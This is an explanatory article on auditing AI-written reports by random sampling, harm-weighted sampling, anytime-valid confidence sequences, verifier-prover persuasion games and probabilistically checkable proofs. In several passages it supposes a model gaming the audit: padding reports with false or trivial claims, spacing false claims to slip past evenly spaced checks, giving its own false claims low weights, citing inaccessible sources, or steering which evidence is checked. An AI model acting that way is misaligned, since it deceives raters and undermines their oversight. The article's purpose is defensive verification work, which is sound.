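Passing the report anyway would raise the accepted risk from 5% to 20%. Keeping the risk at 5%, the rater can conclude only that the error rate is below 7.8%. In the PCAOB's example, two or more errors in a sample of 60 may be too many, and the auditor has to judge what to do about a single error. The same calculation gives a 19% risk for accepting one error in 60, well above the 5 to 10% that a footnote in the standard gives as a typical allowance.

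A rater who expects a few errors should draw a larger sample. Under each plan below, a report with 5% false claims has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| False claims allowed in the sample | Checks needed | Chance of passing if 1% of claims are false | Chance of passing if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |

Good reports often fail when the smallest sample is used. A report with 1% false claims fails 45% of the time, even though 1% is well within the tolerable rate.

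The rater has to choose a plan before drawing the sample. Suppose a rater passes a report if the first 59 claims checked have no errors. If there is one error, the rater checks 34 more claims and passes the report if those are clean, since the total is then one error in 93. With both ways to pass, a report with 5% false claims has a 7.5% chance of passing.

Auditors must also find out why an error happened. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, IAASA suggests finding and checking every item with that feature. In the water company report, if a figure is wrong because the model read thousands as millions, the rater could check every figure from the same table. An auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after doing enough extra work to be highly certain that the rest of the ledger is unaffected. A fluent explanation from the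 model would not meet that standard. According to the PCAOB, discovering fraud calls for a broader review than discovering a mistake. Similarly, an invented quotation should worry a rater more than a misread digit.

IAASA requires auditors to count an item as an error if they can't check it, perhaps because the documents are lost, and no other test is suitable. Applying the same rule to dead links and inaccessible sources would prevent a model from gaining by citing them.

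Correcting only the errors found in a sample does little to correct the whole population. The PCAOB describes an auditor who checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, which suggests about $60,000 in the whole list. Correcting the sampled items would leave roughly $57,000 in overstatements. If the rater returns the report to the model for revision, the revised report is a new population and needs a new sample.

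### Weighting claims by the harm they could do

So far, a false address for the head office has counted as much as a false statement that the company can repay its loans. Auditors have the same problem with small and large invoices. They solve it with monetary unit sampling, in which they draw individual pounds instead of entries and check the entry that contains each pound. An invoice for £10,000 is a thousand times as likely to be selected as one for £10. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed an early version with Frederick Stephan of Princeton and presented it to statisticians in 1963, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*.

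A rater can sample claims in proportion to the harm each would do if false, instead of in proportion to monetary value. Election auditors have made a similar substitution. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes drawing batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain.

For the 400-claim report, suppose the rater assigns weights that add up to 1,000 and is willing to tolerate false claims with a total weight of 50. If the false claims do weigh 50, a random point of weight lands on one of them 5% of the time, so 60 points should hit about three. The chance that none does is about e⁻³, or 0.05. Auditors call the 3 a confidence factor, and it gives the spacing between selections:

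interval = 50 / 3 ≈ 16.7, selections = 1,000 / 16.7 ≈ 60.

To draw the sample, the rater lays the claims end to end along a line of length 1,000, each with a length equal to its weight. The rater picks a random starting point in the first 16.7 units, say 7.2, and marks that point and every 16.7 units after it, at 23.9, 40.5 and so on. Every claim with a mark on it is checked.

| Example of a claim | Number of claims | Weight of each | Chance of a check | Expected checks |
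|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company can repay its loans next year" | 10 | 25 | 100% | 10 |
| "Leakage fell by 12%" | 90 | 5 | 30% | 27 |
| "The head office has four floors" | 300 | 1 | 6% | 18 |

The 60 marks land on about 55 different claims, because some of the heaviest claims get two. Any claim heavier than the interval between marks always gets at least one. If two of the ten heaviest claims were false, this method would always find both, whereas a sample of 60 claims drawn with equal chances would miss both 72% of the time. Padding the report with trivial true statements also helps the prover little, because they add hardly any weight.

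Evenly spaced marks can miss errors when the list has a pattern that matches the interval, and IAASA warns auditors to check for such patterns. A prover that knew the interval could place fifty false claims of weight 1 about one interval apart, and the marks would then miss all of them nine times in ten. Shuffling the list before making the marks prevents this.

The weights also have to be set carefully, because a claim with zero weight is never sampled. The National Academies advise auditors to examine items with a recorded value of zero separately. A model that could set the weights could make its false claims less likely to be checked by giving them low weights.

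A simpler method is stratification, dividing the population into groups and sampling each one. IAASA describes an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. An auditor who samples those items can draw a conclusion about that 90%, but needs other evidence for the rest. A rater could separate quotations, figures copied from the accounts and the model's own calculations, then check more items from the group with the highest error rate. The rater should check every claim where a single error would be unacceptable.

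### Claims that are partly wrong

Suppose one of the marks falls on "Leakage fell by 12%", but the true figure is 10%. The rater judges this mistake to be a fifth as harmful as a completely false claim. Auditors call that fraction, 0.2, the taint. Each mark represents 16.7 units of the report, so the best estimate of the harm in the whole report is 0.2 × 16.7, or about 3.3.

The rater also needs an upper limit. Textbook margins of error work badly here because most items contain no error, and a clean sample would give a margin of zero. Many auditors instead use the Stringer bound, which starts with an allowance for what a clean sample could have missed and adds a further allowance for each error found, in proportion to its taint. At 5% risk, the starting allowance is about 3.00 intervals. The most serious error adds up to 1.75 more and the next up to 1.55. For the one partial error, the bound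 is

16.7 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.2) ≈ 56.

This is above 50, so the report fails, even though the estimated harm is only 3.3. A completely false claim would have raised the bound to 79. Under the 60-mark plan, any error, however small, makes the report fail. With 80 marks, the interval would be 12.5, the same partial error would give a bound of about 42, and the report would pass.

Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, report that the Stringer bound is usually much larger than the true total error, so auditors may reject acceptable accounts. The bound also assumes that no item is wrong by more than its full value, so if claims are sampled this way, each claim's weight has to reflect the most damage it could do if wrong. Statisticians are still working on alternatives. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026)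 studies one that relies on a conjecture Vlassis and Thomas proved the same year.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

The rater who checked 34 extra claims went wrong by using the result so far to decide whether to continue. A confidence sequence allows this because it provides an interval after every check, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen in advance. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to let election officials stop counting ballots by hand as soon as the evidence confirms the announced winner.

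*Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (Hendriks, 2021) explains the underlying idea through gambling. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that at least 5% of the claims are false. Before each random draw, the gambler stakes 80% of the money on the claim being true. If it is true, the stake comes back multiplied by 1/0.95. Otherwise the stake is lost. The game is fair if exactly 5% of the claims are false, and the gambler loses on average if more are. In either case, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The rater can therefore reject the hypothesis whenever the gambler reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting it wrongly.

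Each true claim multiplies the money by 0.2 + 0.8/0.95 ≈ 1.042, and each false one multiplies it by 0.2. The gambler reaches £20 after 73 true claims in a row, or after 113 checks if one of the first 73 claims is false. The fixed plans needed 59 and 93 checks, so being able to stop at any time requires 14 more checks in the first case and 20 more in the second. A gambler who staked everything each time would need only 59 true claims in a row, but would lose all the money at the first false one.

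Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply confidence sequences to ledgers whose entries differ in value. They point out that an auditor who accepts no risk should check entries from the largest down until the remainder is too small to matter. In the 400-claim report, this would take 350 checks, compared with about 55 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk.

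Their method can also use an AI system's predictions of which entries are wrong, and its conclusion remains sound even if the predictions are poor, though the audit then takes longer. If a prediction makes an entry four times as likely to be selected as its value alone would, an error found there counts a quarter as much. This correction lets a rater concentrate on suspicious claims and still draw a valid conclusion about the whole report, as long as every claim has a known chance of selection.

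In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (October 2026) adapted these methods to mislabelled data. They studied 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, of the kind used to set conservation payments to landowners. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them. Labelling a cow as a lion can greatly inflate the score, while confusing two common, closely related species may hardly change it. Lin and colleagues therefore favour checking records where a correction is likely and would change the score substantially.

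In a replay of the experts' corrections, the new method needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier confidence sequence needed 4,021, and the better of two methods by Shekhar and colleagues needed 2,016. Their other method, which chose records by their predicted chance of being wrong, typically had not finished after 5,000, so poor predictions can greatly increase the number of reviews needed. When the new method drew records uniformly at random, it needed 814 reviews, which suggests that most of its improvement over the earlier sequence came from how it used each review, not from which records it chose. Even 603 is far more than 59, because measuring an error rate precisely is harder than showing that a nearly clean list has an error rate below a ceiling.

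They also tried a faster method that relies on a statistical model of the errors. It estimated the diversity score after a median of 250 reviews, and its interval contained the true score at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs. But only 71 runs had the true score inside every interval up to that point, so an auditor who could stop at any time could not rely on the interval as much. They treated the experts' labels as correct in all these results.

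### Internal controls, liability and fraud

Financial auditors can often manage with small samples because they have other evidence. As a rough guide, the PCAOB treats the overall risk of missing a serious error as a product:

overall risk = inherent risk × control risk × other-test risk × sampling risk.

Inherent risk is how prone the account is to serious error before any safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards fail to stop such an error, and other-test risk is the chance that the auditor's other tests miss it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, these three are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.15. An auditor who wants an overall risk of 0.05 can accept a sampling risk of 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33. With a tolerable error rate of 5%, that would take 22 clean checks instead of 59.

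A rater with an AI-written report seldom has grounds for such a discount. A program that tests every link and searches for every quotation could serve as one of the other tests, but somebody would first have to measure how many false claims it misses. Auditors of large American companies also have to audit internal controls, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) suggest in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* that these requirements may have changed how much the largest firms sample.

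People who keep a ledger can lose their jobs or go to prison for falsifying it. A survey cited by the National Academies found that unintentional human error was the most likely cause of errors in accounts. The cause doesn't change the arithmetic of sampling, but it does affect what error rate is tolerable. Accidental errors in 4% of claims will probably be scattered over matters large and small, but if a model has learned which false claims earn higher scores, the same 4% may all favour the conclusion the rater wants to hear.

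Sampling is also weak against a single deliberate lie. In the 400-claim report, a lone false claim of weight 5 goes unchecked 70% of the time. A rater can guarantee that every decisive claim is checked by giving each one a weight above 16.7, but has to recognise those claims beforehand.

### Testing for omissions

A sample of recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so auditors look for omissions by sampling from another source. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor who suspects unrecorded sales samples the company's shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

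A rater could similarly start from the water company's annual report. Suppose it has 200 notes that a careful reader would expect the AI-written report to reflect. The rater draws 59 of them and looks for each in the AI's report. If all 59 are there, the rater can conclude that fewer than 5% of the notes are missing. But if the AI left out only the note on page 88, which explains the new way of estimating leakage, the sample has a 30% chance of including it. The test also can't find a problem that the annual report omits, so the rater might draw a second sample from the regulator's published decisions.

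Deciding what belongs on the list takes judgement. A shipment either appears in the accounts or does not, but a good summary leaves out most of its source, so two raters could disagree about whether omitting a note is an error. They should settle that before drawing the sample.

### Audits of AI output so far

Researchers use random samples to check AI output, though usually without a tolerable error rate or a stated risk. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), Wang used an AI pipeline to select 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests for language models, then reviewed a random sample of 100, drawn by year, and confirmed that 99 belonged. If one treats this as a simple random sample, the share of wrongly included papers is below 4.7% at 5% risk, so there could still be almost 700.

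The AI also labelled each paper in seven categories, such as subject and scoring method. Wang's main findings rest on those labels, but the sample did not test their accuracy. Wang also checked some of the papers that the pipeline had rejected, which tests for omissions, but most of the 1.15 million papers the pipeline started with were never read in full.

Luo and colleagues' reviews of flagged contradictions and extracted claims, described earlier, were similar. They were meant to test a checking program, not to judge any one memo. Published examples of a full audit of a single long AI-written report are hard to find and may not exist yet. Such an audit would include weights for harm, a tolerable error set in advance and a separate search for omissions. Nobody seems to have measured how far two raters would agree on the weights, or how a model would change its reports if trained against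 such an audit.

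## When the party making the claim steers the check

A random sample doesn't use the prover's information about its own report. A model that has written forty claims about a water company may be able to point the rater to the most informative evidence, but it could also choose whatever looks best. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how much a verifier can learn from a prover who always wants the verifier to accept.

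In one of their examples, a worker applies for a job and describes two previous ones. The employer has time to interview only one of the two former bosses. Suppose the worker's performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and the two scores independent. The employer wants to hire the worker if the scores add up to at least 1, which is true of half the applicants. The worker knows both scores and wants the job whatever they are.

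### Two facts and one check

The table compares four rules that the employer could follow.

| Rule | Unqualified and hired | Qualified and rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the worker, check the first job, hire if the score is at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random, hire if it matches | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Let the worker pick the job, hire if the score is at least 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
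| Let the worker pick the job, hire if the score is at least 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |

Letting the worker pick the job helps only if the employer also requires a higher score to account for the worker's choice. If the employer picks a job and finds a score of 0.6, the other score could be anything from 0 to 1, so there is a 60% chance that it is at least the 0.4 the worker needs. If the worker picked the better job, the other score lies between 0 and 0.6, and the chance is only (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or 1/3. For a better score of z, where z is at least 1/2, the chance is (2z − 1)/z, which reaches 1/2 at z = 2/3.

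### The L-principle

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the chance of a mistake below 1/6, whatever combination of questions, checks and random draws it uses. Their proof compares three workers. Dana, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, is qualified. Omar, with 0.6 and 0.2, and Ruth, with 0.3 and 0.5, are not. Omar and Ruth each share one score with Dana, so the three form an L on a graph of the two scores. The L-principle is that, under any rule, the chances of misjudging each of the three workers add up to at least 1.

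To see why, suppose Dana says whatever gives Dana the best chance, and Omar and Ruth say the same thing. Rejecting Dana is a mistake. If the employer hires Dana after checking the first job, the same check would get Omar hired, and if the employer checks the second job, Ruth would be hired. An employer who hires without checking hires all three. Every random draw therefore leads to at least one mistake. Omar and Ruth may have something better to say, but that would only increase the total number of mistakes.

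The 2/3 rule rejects qualified workers whose scores are both below 2/3. On the graph they fill a triangle with an area of 1/18. Subtracting 1/3 from either of their scores gives an unqualified worker, so every point in the triangle belongs to an L of its own, and any rule's mistakes across these Ls must cover an area of at least 1/18. Glazer and Rubinstein fit three such families of Ls into the graph without overlap, so the minimum total area of mistakes is 3/18, or 1/6.

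With other odds, the employer may do worse, but with two facts the best rule never errs more than a third of the time. Let δ be the share of applicants who qualify. Rejecting everybody errs with probability δ. Asking for both scores and checking one at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because an unqualified applicant has to lie about at least one score and the check exposes that lie at least half the time. The smaller of these is at most 1/3. The error reaches 1/3 if each score has three equally likely values and an applicant qualifies only when the two match, because the employer can then do no better than to reject everybody.

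### When to draw the fact at random

In the hiring example, a fixed bar is as good as any random rule, but with three facts a random rule may do better than any fixed one. Suppose each fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the prover deserves a yes if at least two are true. The best fixed rule is to say yes if the prover can show that fact 1 or fact 2 is true. It errs when exactly one of those two is true and fact 3 is false, which is two of the eight possible cases, or 1/4.

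The verifier can do better by asking the prover to name two true facts, then tossing a coin to decide which to check. A prover with two or three true facts always passes. A prover with only one has to name a false fact as well, and passes half the time. This happens in three of the eight cases, so the chance of a mistake is 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16. Checking one of the three facts at random without asking the prover anything would give the wrong answer 1/4 of the time, so the verifier needs both the prover's advice and the coin.

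The coin makes the prover commit to claims about two facts, although the verifier will check only one. As in a spot-check, the random choice must come after the prover has made its claims. A later paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), showed that randomness never helps a verifier when the prover decides which evidence to show.

Random checks also help when one fact means little on its own. In another of the 2004 examples, a judge should release a suspect if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. If each witness has three equally likely accounts, the judge errs 1/6 of the time when checking a random witness and 2/9 of the time under the best fixed rule.

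### Keeping to the rule

Suppose an employer announces a bar of 2/3 and workers show their better score. A worker who shows 0.65 is more likely than not to be unqualified, so the employer has no reason to lower the bar for that worker. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that whenever there are two facts, the best rule is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Titova and Zhang (2025) report in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that later papers found conditions under which the same is true of other persuasion problems.

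Committing to a rule is still useful because other, worse equilibria can exist. Suppose qualified workers show their lower score and unqualified ones their higher score. If the employer then finds it best to reject everybody, no worker gains by showing something else, and the evidence goes unused. If the employer announces a rule beforehand, workers know what to show. Commitment may also matter more when the prover has mixed motives. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) finds that, without commitment, a prover who wants to inform can be much worse at getting the truth across if they also have even a small desire to persuade.

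Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, studied a verifier who cannot commit. A seller knows which features of a product are good, and a buyer can check one before deciding whether to buy. In what they call a top-k equilibrium, the seller names the k best features without ranking them, and the buyer checks one of them at random and buys if it is good. In their example, the product has four features, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and each good one is worth 1 to the buyer.

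| What the seller names | Chance of a sale | Highest price at which this works |
|---|---|---|
| The best feature | 80% | 1.67 |
| The two best | 70% | 2.00 |
| The three best | 60% | 2.33 |

If the seller says nothing, the buyer checks a random feature and, at any price between 1 and 3, buys half the time. At a price of 1.50, both sides gain when the seller names the best feature, and the buyer's average gain rises from 0.75 to 0.80. At 1.90, a buyer who knew the best feature would rather check one of the other three, because finding that the best one is good would tell the buyer too little about the rest. The seller then has to be vaguer and name two features. Above 2.33, nothing the seller says increases the chance of a sale.

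Ball and Gao also prove a limit on any single check. A product with j − 1 good features must sell at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j, because its seller can say whatever the better product's seller would say, and only a check of the missing feature reveals the difference. A forty-claim report with one false claim therefore passes at least 39/40 as often as a perfect one, averaged over which claim is false. The argument relies only on what the prover can copy, so a verifier who commits to a rule faces the same limit. Checking one claim at random already reaches this limit, so the prover's advice cannot improve a rater's chance of catching a lone error with one check.

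### When one check reveals everything

A verifier who can't reliably catch a lie may still be able to remove the incentive to lie. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, describe a firm that can test a job candidate in either maths or coding. The candidate wants the firm to believe that the sum of the two skills is as high as possible. The firm asks the candidate what share of the total is maths, and uses that share as the probability of giving the maths test.

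Suppose the candidate's skills are 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding. An honest candidate reports that maths makes up a share of 0.75 of the total. If the firm then tests maths and finds 0.6, it infers that coding is 0.2, and a coding test would reveal the maths skill in the same way. If the candidate reports a share of 0.5, the firm believes that the skills are equal, so it infers a total of 1.2 after a maths test and 0.4 after a coding test. The firm chooses each test with probability one half after this report, so the average is 0.8, the true total. No other false report does better, so the firm can learn both skills from one test.

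The same arithmetic applies to a report that earns one point for each true claim. Suppose a model has 30 true claims and considers adding 10 false ones. If it adds them, a rater checks one of the 40 claims at random and awards 40 points if it is true and none if it is false. The expected score is 0.75 × 40 = 30, the same as for submitting only the true claims. Deducting a point for a failed check would make adding the false claims lower the expected score. This scoring removes the reward for false claims, but it gives a reader little protection from any one report, because a padded report still passes three times in four.

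Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is possible when the skills add up or partly substitute for each other, but not when they are strict complements, so that having both is worth more than the sum of having each alone. Suppose the job is worth something only to a candidate with both skills. To stop people who can only code from claiming both, the firm would always have to test maths, and to stop people who know only maths, it would always have to test coding. A report that is useful only if every claim is true has the same problem.

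### Who should choose the check

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2023), Burdea, Montero and Sefton tested Glazer and Rubinstein's two-fact problem in a laboratory experiment with 540 participants. They had first reported part of it in 2020. The prover saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, told the verifier what they were, and earned a point if the verifier accepted. The verifier earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In the main version, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11.

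With no evidence, verifiers made the right decision 52% of the time, slightly less often than if they had rejected every hand. They were right 78% of the time when they could check one card of their choice and 77% when the prover chose which card to reveal, which was not a significant difference. In the best equilibrium, where the verifier accepts hands with a card of at least 7, they would have been right 81% of the time in both cases.

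The two groups reached similar results in different ways. Provers showed their higher card 96% of the time, but verifiers checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, as if they were auditing at random to catch liars. When verifiers chose the card, they accepted 44% of bad hands that contained a 7 or higher, compared with 68% when provers chose. But they also accepted more of the bad hands without such a card (23% compared with 14%), usually because the card they checked matched the claim.

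Verifiers who let the prover choose would have done better with a stricter rule. When the prover claimed a good hand and truthfully showed a 6, these verifiers accepted more than 40% of the time, though rejecting was clearly better. Accepting only if the prover claimed a good hand and showed at least a 7 would have earned over 99% of what was possible against these provers. Burdea and colleagues caution that giving up control of the check could hurt verifiers more when the claims and evidence are more complex.

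### Setting the bar for an AI-written report

A rater can therefore use evidence that a model has selected if the rule for accepting it already allows for the selection. The rule may also restrict which evidence counts. In an example from the 2006 paper, a prover deserves a yes if at least three of five facts support its case, but has time to show only two. Each fact is equally likely to support the case or not. A verifier who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible combinations, those with exactly two supporting facts.

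If the verifier instead lists the facts in a fixed order and accepts only two neighbouring ones, the mistakes fall to 5 in 32. In four of these, the only two supporting facts are neighbours, so the verifier wrongly accepts. In the fifth, facts 1, 3 and 5 support the case, so the prover deserves a yes but has no neighbouring pair to show. A rater could do something similar by deciding, before seeing the report, which two of five financial measures would together be convincing.

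These rules depend on assumptions that a rater of AI-written reports can rarely confirm. Glazer and Rubinstein's verifier knows how likely each combination of facts is, and a check always reveals the truth. Carroll and Egorov's method doesn't need these probabilities, but it requires knowing exactly what the prover gains from each belief. A version that treats every mismatch as a lie fails if tests are slightly inaccurate, because honest candidates also produce mismatches.

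As with selected quotations, the rater must know how many facts the prover could choose from. The bar of 2/3 suits a choice between two independent scores, but the highest of ten such scores clears it 98% of the time.

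## Proofs that can be checked by reading a few places

If a forty-claim report contains one error, a rater who checks one claim at random has a one in forty chance of finding it. Ordinary mathematical proofs have the same weakness. If one of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis were wrong, a reader who checked a thousand lines at random would have about a one in 17,000 chance of finding it.

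A single invalid step is enough to "prove" anything. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* gives the example of the well-known "proofs" that 1 = 2. One version starts from a = b. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², so (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), so a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. The only bad step is dividing both sides by a − b, which is zero. But evidence can be rewritten so that a single error shows up almost everywhere.

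### Spreading an error

Suppose two people hold copies of a ledger with ten entries, each a whole number from 0 to 100, and want to know whether the copies match. If one entry differs, comparing a random entry reveals it one time in ten. They could instead use the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial,

p(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉x⁹,

then pick a random x from 0 to 100 and compare their values of p(x), keeping only the remainder on division by 101. If the copies differ by 7 in the entry a₃, the two values differ by 7x³, which leaves a remainder of zero only when x = 0. One comparison therefore reveals the difference 100 times in 101.

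If several entries differ, the differences can cancel out, but only rarely. Mathematicians call the numbers from 0 to 100, with this remainder arithmetic, the field of 101 elements. Because 101 is prime, a polynomial of degree d (one whose highest power is xᵈ) is zero for at most d values of x, as in ordinary algebra. Two different ledgers can therefore agree at no more than 9 of the 101 values, so comparing them at a random value tells them apart at least 91% of the time.

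The list of 101 values is an error-correcting encoding of the ledger. Engineers use such encodings to recover messages sent over noisy channels, because the encodings of two different messages differ in most places. This encoding is ten times as long as the ledger, and most of its numbers would mean nothing to a bookkeeper.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds used a similar idea to check the product of two matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, entry by entry, and adding the results. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

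Suppose a prover offers a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The verifier tosses a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C were correct, the two would always match, because A(Br) = (AB)r. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so C fails. It also fails if r is (0, 1). The other two lists, (0, 0) and (1, 0), leave out the column with the error, so C passes. One trial therefore catches this error half the time.

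Any wrong C passes a trial with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, and suppose its entry in row j and column k is not zero. Fix the results of every coin toss except the one for column k. Row j of Dr is then a fixed number if that coin gives 0, and the same number plus the nonzero entry if it gives 1. These can't both be zero, so C fails for at least one of the two outcomes. The probability that a wrong C passes t independent trials is therefore at most 1/2ᵗ.

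The checks save more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. Twenty trials take at most 60 million and miss an error less than once in a million times. A verifier who used those 60 million multiplications to recompute entries could check 60,000 of the million, and would miss a single wrong entry 94% of the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with 20 × 20 matrices, five trials take 11,700 additions and multiplications, while computing the whole product takes 15,600.

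### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' test needs nothing from the prover except C. A verifier who can also ask questions can check much longer calculations. Suppose a prover claims that

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂

adds up to 4 when x₁ and x₂ each take the values 0 and 1. The four terms are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true and easy to check directly. With 40 variables there would be over a trillion terms. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which replaces the long addition with a short conversation. In the field of 101 elements, it goes like this:

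1. The prover adds up g over x₂ only, leaving x₁ open, and sends the result: s(x₁) = g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) = 4x₁.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.
3. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and works out s(37) = 148, which leaves a remainder of 47.
4. The verifier checks that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 37 + 111 = 148, which also leaves 47, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. Sending 4x₁ would fail step 2, so the prover has to send another polynomial of degree 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 5x₁. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one value, and 5x₁ agrees with 4x₁ only at 0. Step 4 fails unless the verifier draws a value where the two polynomials agree, so the prover passes with probability at most 1/101.

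With more variables, the sum in step 4 would still be too long for the verifier, so the prover sends a second polynomial, with x₂ open, and the verifier draws a second random number. As *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) explains, a prover who lied in the first round now has to defend another false sum with one variable fewer, unless it was lucky. When no variables are left, the verifier computes g once, at the random numbers it has drawn. In the example, the second polynomial would be 37 + 74x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 148, which is again 47 modulo 101. If the verifier then draws 5, both this polynomial and g(37, 5) give 407, which is 3 modulo 101.

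Each extra round gives a lying prover another chance to be lucky, so the limit for two rounds is 2/101. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound:

P(accepting a false sum) ≤ number of variables × degree / size of the field.

For 40 variables and degree 3, the field of 101 elements is useless because the bound is above 1. In the field of remainders on division by the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The larger field also prevents the verifier from confusing 4 with 105, since the two numbers leave the same remainder on division by 101 but not on division by the larger prime.

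The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. In the field of 101 elements, x¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every x except 0. The polynomial 4x + 1 − x¹⁰⁰ therefore equals 4x everywhere except at 0, where it is 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4, which add to 5. If the verifier did not check the degree, a prover who claimed 5 could send this polynomial and escape detection 100 times in 101.

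### Proving that something does not exist

The sum-check protocol can prove some claims that probably have no short certificate. An example is the claim that every one of the 8³⁰, or 2⁹⁰, possible schedules for the conference with 30 talks and 8 time slots has a conflict.

To use sum-check, the prover and verifier first turn the claim into a sum. Three bits (numbers that are 0 or 1) can give the slot of each talk, so 90 bits describe a schedule. For two bits a and b, the expression

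ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. Multiplying three such expressions gives 1 when two talks share a slot, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0 in that case. The product of these differences over all forbidden pairs of talks is therefore 1 for a schedule without conflicts and 0 for any other. Adding it up over all 2⁹⁰ schedules counts those without conflicts, and the prover claims that the total is 0.

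The conversation takes 90 rounds. Each talk can conflict with at most 29 others, so the degree in each variable is at most 29. If the field has more than 2⁹⁰ elements, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 90 × 29 / 2⁹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. A laptop could do the verifier's part almost instantly. The prover may need an impossible amount of computing power, because the obvious way to find its answers is to go through every schedule.

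Shamir soon extended the method to its limit by proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims that a prover can establish by answering a polynomial-time verifier's questions, with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class of claims that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such claim is that the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. An ordinary certificate would seem to need a reply to every possible line of play, but an interactive proof needs only a short series of questions and answers.

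Interaction helps only if the prover can't predict the questions. Goldreich (2025), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, points out that a prover who could predict them could just write down the whole conversation and send it as an ordinary certificate. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* illustrates random questions with a blind wine tasting. Suppose you claim that an expensive wine tastes different from a cheap one. A friend tosses a coin out of sight, pours one of the two, and asks you which it is. If you can't taste the difference, you have one chance in 1,024 of naming ten glasses correctly.

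The friend has to keep the coin hidden, but the verifier in the sum-check protocol announces each random number as soon as it draws it. The verifier only has to wait for the prover to send the polynomial before drawing the number. Goldreich notes that every claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the verifier hides nothing, though that proof may be more complicated.

### The PCP theorem

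In 1992, Arora, Safra and four colleagues proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which concerns written proofs that can be checked without questioning the prover. It states that every NP claim has a proof format, at most polynomially longer than an ordinary certificate, that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the proof is. If the claim is true, some proof always passes, but if it is false, any purported proof passes with probability at most 1/2.

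Later work reduced the number of bits the verifier reads to three, with a chance of error just above 1/2. The chance of error falls quickly as the verifier reads more bits, and Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, puts it at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for 300 bits. The verifier also needs very little randomness, since 20 coin tosses are enough to pick one of a million places.

Any NP claim can be written as a list of constraints on three bits each, so that a proof is a string of bits that satisfies them all. Checking one random constraint requires reading only three bits. But an attempted proof of a false claim may violate just one constraint in a million, and the check would then almost always miss it. The difficult part is rewriting the constraints so that every attempted proof of a false claim violates a substantial share of them.

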